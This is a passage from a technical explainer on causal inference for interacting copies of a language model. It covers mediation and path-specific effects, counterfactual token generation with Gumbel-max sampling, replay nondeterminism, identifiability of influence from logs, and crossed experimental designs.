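An experimenter can measure the total effect by randomizing A's choice, and the controlled direct effect by setting both the choice and the message. Natural effects are harder to measure, because B(1, M(0)) combines code from a run in which A used the new library with the message from a run in which A used the old one. Pearl credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with pointing out in 1992 that measuring them in medicine would require testing the same patients twice, with and without the treatment. Randomly assigning patients to two groups is not enough.

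Analysts therefore rely on assumptions, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four that are sufficient. Let C be the common causes that the analyst has recorded. The first three assumptions are that no unrecorded cause affects both A's choice and B's choice, both A's choice and the message, or both the message and B's choice. The fourth is that B(a, m) is independent of M(a*) given C, even when a and a* are different choices. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to different versions of the same run. Random assignment can ensure that the first three hold, but no ordinary experiment can test the fourth, because no run shows both quantities.

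The figures of 0.18 and 0.12 above depend on it. Without it, the average of B(1, M(0)) could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the natural direct effect anything from −0.14 to 0.26, even if every experiment that sets A's choice and the message gave the same results. The lower end occurs when B, on seeing new code, does the opposite of what the message recommends in exactly the runs where A would have recommended the new library after using the old one.

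For copies of a model, an operator can often make the assumption true by design. Pearl notes that it always holds in causal models that have no loops and whose variables have independent noise. These conditions are met if the software uses separate random numbers to generate the message and B's choice, and C includes everything else that affects both. The assumption can fail if the software reuses one seed for both.

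### Shared memory and a shared file

Suppose the copies estimate how many hours a task will take, and A's estimate reaches B through a shared file and shared memory. The software also summarises the file into memory. The effects are linear, with coefficients of 0.5 from A's estimate to the file, 0.6 from A's estimate to memory, 0.4 from the file to memory, 0.2 from the file to B's estimate, and 0.5 from memory to B's estimate. If someone raises A's estimate by 10 hours, the figure in the file rises by 5 hours. The figure in memory rises by 8 hours, 6 directly from A and 2 through the file. B's estimate rises by 5 hours, 1 directly from the file and 4 from memory.

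| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A → memory → B | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A → file → B | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| A → file → memory → B | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.50 |

Memory's share of the total is 0.40 counting every path through memory, and 0.30 leaving out the path that also runs through the file. The loss would be 0.40 if B could no longer read memory, and 0.30 if A could no longer write to memory directly but the software still summarised the file there. The file's share is likewise 0.20 with the shared path and 0.10 without it. Adding the two larger figures gives 0.60, which is more than the total because both include the shared path.

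Pearl calls the contribution of a chosen set of paths a path-specific effect. To calculate it, one passes the change in A's output only along the arrows in those paths. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried without the change. For A → file → memory → B, the software would have to summarise the changed file while B read the unchanged one.

In the linear example this causes no difficulty, because the average effect depends only on the average contents of the file. In other models, one needs to know which two versions of the file go together in the same run. In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl named a variable like the file a "recanting witness", after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that a variable is a recanting witness if A affects it directly and it leads to B both by a path in the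 chosen set and by a path outside it. Avin and colleagues proved that, in a causal graph without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

Suppose, for example, that A chooses a library and then writes the name of one of three plans, red, green or blue, in the file. The software copies the name into memory, and B raises an alarm if the file and memory differ. A influences B only through the file and memory. A picks red, green and blue with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if it chose the old library, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 if it chose the new one. In real runs the file and memory always match, so B never raises an alarm and the total effect of A's choice of library on the alarm is zero.

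For the effect along A → file → memory → B, however, B reads the plan A would have written after choosing the old library, while memory contains the plan A would have written after choosing the new one. The effect is therefore the proportion of runs in which a different choice of library would have led A to write a different plan. The probabilities are consistent with any proportion from 25% to 100%. Experiments that run A once per case cannot narrow this range, no matter how many cases they include.

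Some parts of the division remain identifiable. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the path that reaches the second mediator without passing through the first, which here is A → memory → B. The file keeps its original value throughout, so two versions of it never conflict. Analysts can also identify the combined effect of the two paths through the file. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) switches A's influence off one path at a time and shows that only the step between those two paths is generally not identifiable. Memory's entire share, which corresponds to 0.40 in the linear example, includes only one of the two paths through the file, so it is not identifiable either.

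### Interventional effects and information transfer

Interventional effects avoid the problem by replacing the mediator's value with a random draw. B receives a memory picked at random from all the runs in which A made another choice, rather than the memory that the same run would have produced under that choice. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) contains an early version, in which the natural direct effect is a special case. These effects require only the distribution of the mediator under each choice, so analysts can identify them even with a recanting witness.

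Díaz describes two drawbacks. One is that the direct and indirect parts may not add up to the total effect of A's choice. In the example with the three plans, B would compare the file with a randomly drawn memory. It would raise an alarm in 65.6% of runs if A chose the new library and in 62.5% if A chose the old one. The parts therefore add up to 0.03, although the total effect is zero.

Caleb Miles identified the other drawback in 2022: an interventional effect can be positive even when the mediator carries no influence in any run. Suppose that in half the runs memory is locked and always recommends the old library, and B does what it recommends. In the other half, the software saves A's choice to memory, but B never opens it. A cannot influence B through memory in either kind of run. The interventional indirect effect is still 0.25, because a memory drawn from runs in which A chose the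 new library recommends that library half the time, and B follows memory in half the runs. Drawing memories separately for each kind of run would give the correct effect, zero, but the operator would have to know that there were two kinds.

Díaz proposes changing the information that travels along particular arrows, as in his method for dividing a covariance. To separate the two paths through the file, he sends an independently redrawn version of the file along one of them. In the example, suppose B reads a plan redrawn for the old library while memory receives the plan from the actual run. The alarm rate would be 68.75% if A chose the new library in that run and 62.5% if it chose the old one, so the path through memory contributes 0.0625. The same calculation for A → file → B gives −0.031. A remainder of −0.031 belongs to neither path, and the three figures sum to the true total of zero.

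With this method, a path that carries no influence always gets zero, and the remainder is also zero unless both paths carry influence. But the analyst has to accept the remainder and can no longer interpret each part as the effect of an action someone could take. That is a serious loss in studies of people. An operator of copies could set up these redraws by running A again, but the results would describe a modified system with alarm rates above 60%, while the real system has no alarms.

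*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) discusses another option, which is to split the cause into components that each act along a separate path. This replaces cross-world comparisons with interventions that someone could in principle perform. With software, the operator could write one version of A's output to memory and another to the file. Separating the two paths that lead out of the file would also require two versions of the file, and the operator would have to decide how to pair them.

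### Reusing the random draws

Robins and Greenland's objection is weaker for language models, because an operator can run the same copy twice under almost identical conditions. An operator who controls the sampler, the code that picks tokens at random, can record its random numbers and reuse them with a different context.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Gumbel-max. At each step, the sampler draws a separate random number for every token from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum:

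token = argmax over t of [log p(t) + u(t)]

This selects each token with exactly the probability p(t) that the model assigned it. To find out what the copy would have written in a different context, one recalculates p(t) for that context and keeps the same u(t). Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes much less space than storing the numbers themselves. Restarting from the original seed may not be enough, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens if, for example, the rerun begins partway through an output.

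In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, it stayed the same for more than a sentence before diverging, and it ended with a reunion instead of regret. Across 4,000 altered outputs, reusing the original random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

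The researchers also used the method for mediation within a single output. They had the model invent people with attributes such as sex, occupation and income, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income. The change in income was a direct effect if they kept the attributes in between fixed, and a total effect if they regenerated those too. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they became men. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. The original data did not show these effects, since the median income was identical for both sexes.

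Reusing random numbers does not change the average effect being measured, but it can make the estimate more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, call this coupling and note that it changes how outputs pair up but not how likely each output is. They used it to compare different models and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The same reasoning applies to one copy with two contexts. Suppose a message raises B's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.6. With separate random numbers, the difference between a run with the message and a run without it has a variance of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With shared random numbers, the message switches B to cooperating in 10% of pairs and never switches B the other way, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The operator then needs less than a fifth as many pairs for the same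 precision.

### Why the choice of sampler matters

Claims about individual runs depend on the coupling. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can agree about the results of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. A language model's probabilities do not determine this, because there is more than one way to turn them into a random choice.

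One alternative to Gumbel-max is inverse transform sampling. The sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random point. Suppose the order is red, green, blue. When A chooses the old library, green occupies the segment from 0.5 to 0.75. When A chooses the new one, green occupies the segment from 0.25 to 0.625. In half the runs in which A originally wrote green, the same random point would now give blue, even though green has become more likely and the ratio of blue's probability to green's has not changed.

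Gumbel-max rules this out. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove that it satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original only if its probability has increased relative to the original's. Green and blue both rise by a factor of 1.5, so every green stays green and every blue stays blue. Only red, whose probability halves, changes in some runs.

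| How the two runs are linked | Runs in which A's plan changes |
|---|---|
| Same random numbers, Gumbel-max | 25% |
| Same random number, inverse transform, order red, green, blue | 37.5% |
| Same random number, inverse transform, order green, red, blue | 25% |
| New random numbers | 68.75% |

These percentages are also the path-specific effect along A → file → memory → B. An operator can now calculate this effect exactly, but the result depends on details of the sampler, such as the order of the tokens, that do not affect how often A writes each plan. With only two plans, Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling would give the same result.

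Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max by citing Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and a person chooses the option with the highest total. If a sampler of this form chooses among more than two options and matches a language model's probabilities, its noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. They acknowledge that their defense relies on precedent and that other samplers may also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues add that whether this property is appropriate depends on the application.

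The case for using Gumbel-max is stronger if the operator's own software already uses it. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, is one implementation of it. If the operator's software does use Gumbel-max, 25% correctly describes what that software would have done with the same random numbers. The figure still depends on both the model and the sampler, so it might not hold for a server that used the same weights with another sampler.

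If nobody recorded the random numbers, researchers can use Ravfogel and colleagues' method to draw plausible values from the finished text and the model's probabilities, assuming a Gumbel-max sampler. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that these reconstructed values always make the original token more likely in the altered context than new random numbers would. In the example, the probability of red after A chooses the new library is 0.25 with new random numbers, but 0.5 with values reconstructed from runs where A originally wrote red.

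### Limits of exact replay

All of this assumes that the same weights, context and random numbers produce the same output. They may not, because rounding differences affect models even at temperature zero. With Gumbel-max, a tiny difference in the calculated probabilities can change the token when the two highest sums are almost equal, and the model then generates later tokens from a different context.

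Batch size is only one source of these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that outputs varied between them even at temperature zero. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation in the probability of the top token.

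A replay may also run on a server that uses a different numerical precision from the original. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a correction that brings outputs at different precisions closer together and adds less than 4% to response time for small batches on one type of processor. The correction does not guarantee identical outputs, which matters for exact replays and audit trails.

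An operator can check for this problem by first replaying runs with nothing changed. If 3% of these replays differ from the original, a changed output after a message is edited does not by itself prove that the edit caused the change. The operator would have to compare how often outputs change with and without the edit, which gives the edit's average effect but does not show whether it changed the output in any particular run.

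## What logs can and cannot identify

Operators often have only a log of what their copies did, and no experiment. A quantity such as the effect of A's choice on B is identifiable from a log if any two causal accounts that give it different values also predict different data. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses this definition. If two accounts predict the same data but give the effect different values, a longer log will not show which is right.

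### Two accounts of one log

Suppose a log covers 1,000 runs in which copies A and B each chose to cooperate or defect. Both cooperated in 410 runs, both defected in 410, only A cooperated in 90, and only B cooperated in 90. They agreed in 82% of runs, and the correlation between their choices was 0.64.

In the framing account, the copies never communicate. As in the earlier game, both see the same framing, and each cooperates with probability 0.9 if it is friendly and 0.1 if it is hostile, but nobody logged the framing. In the copying account, A cooperates half the time regardless of the framing and sends its choice to B. B copies that choice with probability 0.64 and otherwise cooperates half the time, so they agree in 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of runs.

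Both accounts give the same probability to each of the four combinations of choices. Mixtures of the two fit equally well. If B copies A with probability 0.25 and the framing alone would produce a correlation of 0.52, the total correlation is again 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.64.

The economist Charles Manski worked out how far such data can narrow the range of possible effects without further assumptions. A cooperated in half the runs and defected in the other half, and the log does not record what B would have done in any run if A had chosen differently. At one extreme, B would always have matched A's changed choice. Making A cooperate rather than defect would then raise B's probability of cooperating from 0.09 to 0.91, an effect of 0.82. At the other extreme, B would always have done the opposite of A's changed choice, and the effect would be 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18. For outcomes with two values,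 this range is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so the log of choices alone cannot establish whether A's cooperation makes B more or less likely to cooperate.

Logging the framing separates the two accounts:

| | Framing account | Copying account |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Correlation across all runs | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlation within each framing | 0 | 0.64 |
| How often A cooperates under the friendly framing | 90% | 50% |
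| Effect of overwriting A's choice | 0 | 0.64 |

For the mixture above, the correlation within framings is 0.25, which is again the effect of A's choice.

Timestamps help much less. If A always chose before B, then B did not influence A, but a framing could still have influenced both. Controlling for B's earlier behaviour does not rule out a shared framing either. Suppose two isolated copies play two rounds under the same unlogged framing. Among runs where B cooperated in the first round, B cooperates in the second with probability 0.89 if A also cooperated in the first and 0.5 if A defected. A's first choice predicts B's second without influencing it, because it gives further evidence about the framing, which B's own first choice reveals only imperfectly.

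### Hidden traits and selected pairs

Shalizi and Thomas prove a general version of this result for social networks. They distinguish contagion, in which people influence those they have ties with, from homophily, in which similar people form ties. Their example is two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. The proof has three steps:

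1. Joey's hidden traits affect his behaviour, so what he did earlier is evidence about his traits.
2. Hidden traits also affect who becomes friends with whom, so given that Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's traits are evidence about Ian's.
3. Ian's traits affect what Ian does later.

Joey's earlier behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. The second step works because the analyst has selected only pairs with a friendship tie, and that tie is a collider, meaning that both people's traits affect whether it forms.

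Suppose each AI agent on a platform has a hidden prompt that independently makes it bold or timid with equal probability. Bold agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and timid ones with probability 0.1. Across all pairs of agents, choices are uncorrelated. But if agents with the same kind of prompt are four times as likely to follow each other as agents with different prompts, 80% of linked pairs have matching prompts, and the choices of linked agents correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, even though no agent has read anything another wrote.

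Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains even if one adds a third person to the graph, lets the traits change over time, or assumes that all relations are linear. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains why controlling for earlier outcomes fails too. For example, two students might become friends because injuries stopped both from running. If one gains weight within months and the other takes longer, controlling for their weights at the start of the year does not account for what they have in common. Two agents whose prompts both allow more risk near a deadline could likewise behave differently early on and converge later.

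When one agent reads another's posts but not the reverse, an analyst should be cautious about inferring influence from a difference between the two directions. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler made this kind of inference about one-sided friendships in 2007. They argued that if a person's weight follows a named friend's more closely than the friend's follows theirs, the difference points to influence, because similarity should work equally in both directions. But similarity need not be mutual. Lee may be the person most like Pat, while someone else is even more like Lee. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people with no influence, in which people preferred to name friends with middling traits. The difference between the two directions had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 simulations, rather than the 50% expected if the argument were right.

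Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people began with random choices and then repeatedly copied a neighbour, usually one with the same trait. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but after a few hundred steps it predicted choices well, and the direction of the association could reverse within one simulation. If copies of one model mostly exchange messages with each other, the model's name could similarly predict behaviour in a log, even though the copies only picked up habits from one another.

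Shalizi and Thomas find that influence becomes identifiable if the log contains either every variable through which the hidden traits affect behaviour or every variable through which they affect ties. With AI agents, the software can record which model each agent runs on, and among copies with identical weights, the weights cannot explain why some pairs are more alike than others. An operator who runs the whole system can also log every prompt or assign the links at random. On a platform with many operators, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the prompts may be missing from the log. Operators who start from the same template could give their agents both similar interests and similar opinions, which would make the template a hidden trait of the kind the proof describes.

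Even if the traits are hidden, a comparison with a third party can help. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method in which Felix Elwert and Christakis compared the supposed influencer with someone equally similar to the subject who could not have influenced the subject. Any extra association between the subject and the supposed influencer is then presumably due to influence. For copies, the comparison could be an agent with A's weights and prompt whose messages never reached B.

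Another option is to ignore the ties. Shalizi and Thomas suggest repeatedly splitting the population into random halves and testing whether one half's past behaviour predicts the other half's future behaviour. They warn that the test may have very little statistical power. The test also assumes that hidden traits are independent before one selects by ties, so a prompt update that reached every copy at once would look like contagion.

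With some randomization, rough knowledge of the traits can be enough to estimate a causal effect. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, consider a platform that does not know which accounts are human or who interacts with whom, but has a probability that each account is human. They assign a treatment at random, compare groups with different expected shares of humans and different exposure to the treatment, and recover the treatment's effect on humans. The result relies on a particular model of how accounts influence each other, and they checked it on a simulated platform. It gives the effect of the treatment, not the share of a correlation that is due to influence.

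Ogburn raises two further problems. First, if B reads messages from both A and C, the effect of A on B is well defined only once we specify what C writes. Second, correlated outputs contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If every pair among n outputs correlates at ρ, her formula gives an effective sample size of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For estimating an average, 1,000 outputs that correlate at 0.1 are about as informative as 10 independent ones.

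### The reflection problem

Other difficulties arise when copies respond to a whole team. Suppose copies work in teams, and each estimates how many hours a task will take. Manski studied the general case in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), and his linear equation is

y = α + βE(y|x) + γE(z|x) + δx + ηz + u

Here x describes the team, y is one copy's estimate, and z is a feature of that copy's prompt, such as the hours of testing requested. E(y|x) and E(z|x) are the team's averages of y and z. The coefficient β measures how a copy responds to its team's estimates, γ how it responds to its team's prompts, and η how it responds to its own prompt. The term δx covers whatever makes teammates alike without their influencing each other, such as a shared repository or similar hidden instructions, and u is everything else.

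Averaging both sides over the team gives, as long as β is not 1,

E(y|x) = [α + (γ + η)E(z|x) + δx] / (1 − β)

The team's average estimate is therefore an exact linear function of other terms in the equation, so a regression cannot separate its effect from theirs. This is called the reflection problem. Substituting the average back into the equation shows that the data still determine η and the combined coefficient on E(z|x), which is (γ + βη)/(1 − β).

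Suppose both of these equal 1. Then β could be 0.5 and γ zero, so that copies move towards their team's estimates. Or β could be zero and γ 1, so that copies read each other's prompts and ignore the estimates. Both versions predict that adding an hour of testing to every prompt raises the average estimate by 2 hours. But if someone overwrote the estimates a copy sees, raising their average by 10 hours, the copy's own estimate would rise by 5 hours in the first version and not at all in the second.

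An operator who knows the software may be able to rule out one version. If copies cannot see each other's prompts, γ is zero, and in this example β must be 0.5. This works only if prompts vary within teams as well as between them. If all copies in a team have the same prompt, z always equals E(z|x), and an analyst cannot tell a strong response to a copy's own prompt from a weaker response that imitation amplifies. This is a serious limitation because operators often give a whole team of copies one prompt. However, if each copy reads a different set of teammates, an analyst can usually separate β from γ, because a copy C that B never reads can affect B only through the outputs of the copies B does read.

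The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If copies are grouped by weights and prompt, each group's average already reflects everything in the log that affects a copy's output. The equation then fits with β equal to 1 and all other coefficients zero, even if the copies are isolated. Manski concludes that researchers need to know beforehand who responds to whom. He also notes that data on changes over time help only if researchers know how long influence takes, and that most studies of people had no evidence on this. Agent software could supply both kinds of information by recording when each copy opened each file.

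### Imitation and variance

Twin researchers have to separate influence between siblings from shared genes and a shared home. Lindon Eaves published a model of sibling effects in 1976, and Carey (1986), in *Sibling imitation and contrast effects*, extended the analysis to families of different sizes. For two twins, the model is

P1 = G1 + sP2

P2 = G2 + sP1

P1 and P2 are the twins' measured behaviour, such as how much each smokes. G1 and G2 are what genes and environment would produce without influence between the twins. A positive s means imitation and a negative s means contrast. Substituting the second equation into the first gives P1 = G1 + sG2 + s²P1, so

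P1 = (G1 + sG2)/(1 − s²)

and likewise P2 = (G2 + sG1)/(1 − s²). If G1 and G2 each have variance v and correlate at r, then

Var(P1) = Var(P2) = v(1 + 2rs + s²)/(1 − s²)²

Cov(P1, P2) = v(r + 2s + rs²)/(1 − s²)²

Without influence, the variance is v for every kind of pair. With imitation, it is larger the more alike the twins already are, because each tends to push the other further in the direction they both lean. Neale and Maes (2002), in *Methodology for Genetic Studies of Twins and Families*, illustrate this with a trait that is half genetic, where v is 1:

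| | Identical twins (r = 0.5) | Fraternal twins (r = 0.25) | Unrelated children raised together (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (s = 0) | Variance 1.00, correlation 0.50 | Variance 1.00, correlation 0.25 | Variance 1.00, correlation 0 |
| Imitation (s = 0.5) | Variance 3.11, correlation 0.93 | Variance 2.67, correlation 0.88 | Variance 2.22, correlation 0.80 |
| Contrast (s = −0.5) | Variance 1.33, correlation −0.50 | Variance 1.78, correlation −0.69 | Variance 2.22, correlation −0.80 |

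The twin correlations in the last row follow from the formulas. Neale and Maes print 0.33 and −0.38 instead, apparently by mistake.

In correlations alone, imitation looks like the effect of a shared home because it makes all the pairs similar, but the variances distinguish the two. Dividing the gap in variance between identical and fraternal twins by the gap in covariance gives 2s/(1 + s²). With imitation, this is 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.8, so s is about 0.5. Neale and Maes warn that analysing only correlations discards this information.

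Direct influence and common cause can be hard to tell apart in practice. Neale and Maes analysed mothers' ratings of problem behaviour in twin boys in Virginia. The variance was 0.915 for identical twins and 0.689 for fraternal twins. A model with imitation (s = 0.23) fitted somewhat better than one with a shared environment, but both fitted acceptably. They add that there is little evidence of such influence for most traits. *Parent–Child Feedback Predicts Sibling Contrast* (Eaves and Silberg, 2005) shows that a parent who responds to both twins can produce the same pattern as direct influence between them. An orchestrating agent that reads two copies' work and instructs both could do the same.

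As in a twin study, pairs of copies from one model could perhaps be treated like identical twins, and mixed pairs from two models like fraternal twins. The comparison would require both kinds of pair to have the same s, but a copy might give more weight to a message that sounds like its own writing. It would also require the same v, but one model's estimates may vary more than another's. An operator could measure v in isolated runs, but that would require an experiment as well as a log.

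A bigger problem is that language models may not combine information in the way the equations assume. Suppose only A sends its estimate, measured as a deviation from the average, and B uses it in one of three ways. If both copies' own estimates have a variance of 1, the variance of B's final estimate is:

| How B uses A's estimate | Same model (r = 0.6) | Mixed models (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a quarter of it to its own | 1.36 | 1.16 |
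| Averages the two, with a quarter of the weight on A's | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Replaces its own with A's in a quarter of runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If B replaces its estimate outright, the influence can't be detected from the variance. The method also fails for the log of cooperation and defection above, because any choice made half the time has a variance of 0.25, whether a framing or a message caused it.

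### When replay identifies an effect

Suppose a log contains B's full context, the origin of each item in it, the exact weights and the sampling settings. Let m be what A contributed to the context, m′ a replacement, and K everything else in the context. The immediate effect of A's contribution on B is then

E[B | K, m] − E[B | K, m′]

An operator can estimate both terms by running B many times on each context, without assuming anything about hidden common causes. With the weights and settings fixed, B's output depends only on its context and on random draws that are independent of everything else, including the framing and the other copies. Holding the context K fixed therefore blocks every common cause, however strongly it affected A.

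Editing B's context and rerunning B shows which account of the 1,000 runs is right. If B copied A, B's context contains A's message, and changing that message from "cooperate" to "defect" lowers B's probability of cooperating from 0.82 to 0.18. If the shared framing caused the agreement, B's context contains nothing from A, and only an edit to the framing changes B's choice.

Researchers already use replays of this kind. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents a search agent received and reruns the agent from that point, taking everything earlier from the log. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same with an agent's current message. C3, a method that the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes, keeps the history fixed up to one agent's decision and samples other messages the agent could have sent.

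Díaz's method of dividing the correlation between A and B replays A as well, so it requires A's full context in addition to B's.

If the log omits part of B's context, replays can give the wrong result for the original run. Suppose the software had retrieved a note instructing B to follow A's advice, but the log doesn't include it. B might ignore A's message in every replay, even though it followed the message in the original run.

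If the operator doesn't know where the text came from, they can still measure how each piece affected B, but cannot tell whether that effect came from A. A may also have contributed through both a message and a summary that the software saved to memory. Deleting only the message would then miss the summary's effect, and might show no effect at all if either one was enough to persuade B.

The exact weights matter because a provider may update a model without changing its name, in which case the replay measures how a different model responds. Sampling settings can matter just as much. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a message raises the probability that B picks "yes" over "no" from 0.4 to 0.6, an effect of 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the same message raises it from 0.31 to 0.69, an effect of about 0.38. At temperature 0, B switches from always picking "no" to always picking "yes". The original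 random numbers are needed for a claim about one particular run, but not for average effects.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) checks for such differences by replaying unedited steps and reporting how often the agent repeats the same action. A single local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly, but users cannot set the temperature on some current models.

Shah also considers failures that need two causes. Suppose B makes a mistake only if notes from both A and C are wrong. Correcting either note would prevent the mistake, so each seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the total. Shah divides the total using the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order of adding the causes. In a simulated case with a known total of 0.91, two equally responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45. Like an even split of the overlap between a message and a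 framing, these shares do not predict the effect of removing one cause.

### Longer trajectories

The formula covers only B's next output. If the edit makes B run a different command, the log does not contain the result of that command, because nobody ran it. Feeding B the logged result instead would be misleading. For example, B might switch to an old library and then receive test results for the new one.

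*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) therefore models the environment along with the agent. A user's prompt affects the agent's action, the action affects the feedback from the environment, and the agent writes a report based on all three. The researchers use the actual language model for the agent and a learned simulator for the environment, such as a 5G mobile network in one case. Because the simulator may be inaccurate, they generate a set of possible reports instead of just one. The method guarantees how often this set contains a report close to the true alternative report.

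Measuring a message's effect with longer replays also requires comparing edited reruns with unedited reruns from the same point. Suppose a run failed because of a late step that goes wrong half the time, whatever happened before. If an operator deletes an early message from A and reruns everything after it, only half the reruns fail, which makes the message look harmful. But half would also fail with the message left in. Shah points out this problem and looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome.

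A faithful rerun must also include every other copy that would have reacted to B, each with its own context, weights and settings. An operator can easily restore a code repository to an earlier state, but not a live website, another company's agents or a person who has already read an email. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated tools in demonstrations.

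## Experiments with copies that cannot communicate

An experimenter can avoid rerunning many interacting copies by keeping them apart from the start. Each copy runs in a fresh session, with no messages, shared memory or files that another copy can change. This leaves no directed path from one output to another, so any correlation comes from common factors. In the game with two framings, this is the 0.64 that remained without the message. Opening a channel would then show what communication adds.

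The experimenter has to keep every run in the analysis, because choosing runs by their results can make isolated copies' outputs correlate. With few runs, a correlation can also arise by chance. Isolation doesn't show which common factors are responsible for a correlation, so the experimenter has to vary them to find out.

### A crossed design

A crossed design runs every combination of model, question, prompt wording and random seed. The question is the input the copies have in common. Suppose that each output is a number and that

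Y = μ + Q + R + W + E

Here μ is the model's average output, Q is the question's effect on all models, R is this model's own response to the question, W is the effect of the wording on this model's answer, and E is the effect of the random draw. Suppose the last four terms are independent, average zero, and have variances of 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20. The covariance between two isolated runs is then the sum of the variances of the terms they have in common:

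| What the two runs have in common | Covariance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model, question, wording and seed | Var(Q) + Var(R) + Var(W) + Var(E) | 1.00 |
| Model, question and wording | Var(Q) + Var(R) + Var(W) | 0.80 |
| Model and question | Var(Q) + Var(R) | 0.70 |
| Question | Var(Q) | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The total variance is 1, so these covariances are also correlations. Two copies with the same prompt and separate random draws correlate at 0.80. Changing the wording for one of them lowers the correlation to 0.70, so the wording contributes 0.10. Then replacing one copy with a different model lowers it to 0.45, so the model's own response to the question contributes 0.25.

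Real factors may interact in ways this equation leaves out. For instance, the same random numbers might push two copies towards similar answers even when their prompts are worded differently. Runs with the same seed but different wordings would reveal this, which is why the design includes every combination instead of changing one factor at a time. Similarly, if different models react alike to a wording, they will correlate at more than 0.45 when they share both the question and the wording.

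Each combination of model, question and wording needs several runs with different seeds, because with only one run, a change in the answer could come from either the wording or the random draw. The experimenter also has to compute the covariance from pairs of different runs. Averaging five runs per combination and taking the variance of the averages would leave in a fifth of the random variation and give 0.84 instead of 0.80.

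*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a simpler version for one model. If A is the score of an answer and x the question, then

Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)]

The first term is the variance between questions and the second is the variance from sampling. The first term's share of the total is the correlation between two separately sampled answers to the same question.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording to this division and requires that the wordings keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. Otherwise, the experimenter has changed the task, and a lower correlation is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

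### Repeated answers from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment comes close to this design because it repeated every combination of model and question many times. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, the question's effect on all models accounts for about 59% of the variance in errors, each model's own response to the question for about 32%, and the separate random draws for the remaining 9%. Differences between prompt versions accounted for up to 11% of the variance in six of the models.

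Identical weights therefore add about 0.32 to the correlation, compared with two typical models from this group. The other 0.59 also depends on how each model responds to the questions, so 0.32 is not the full share of the correlation due to the weights. The gap would be smaller in a group of more similar models. It may also differ for frontier models, since the models tested had between 3 and 72 billion weights and ran with their reasoning modes off.

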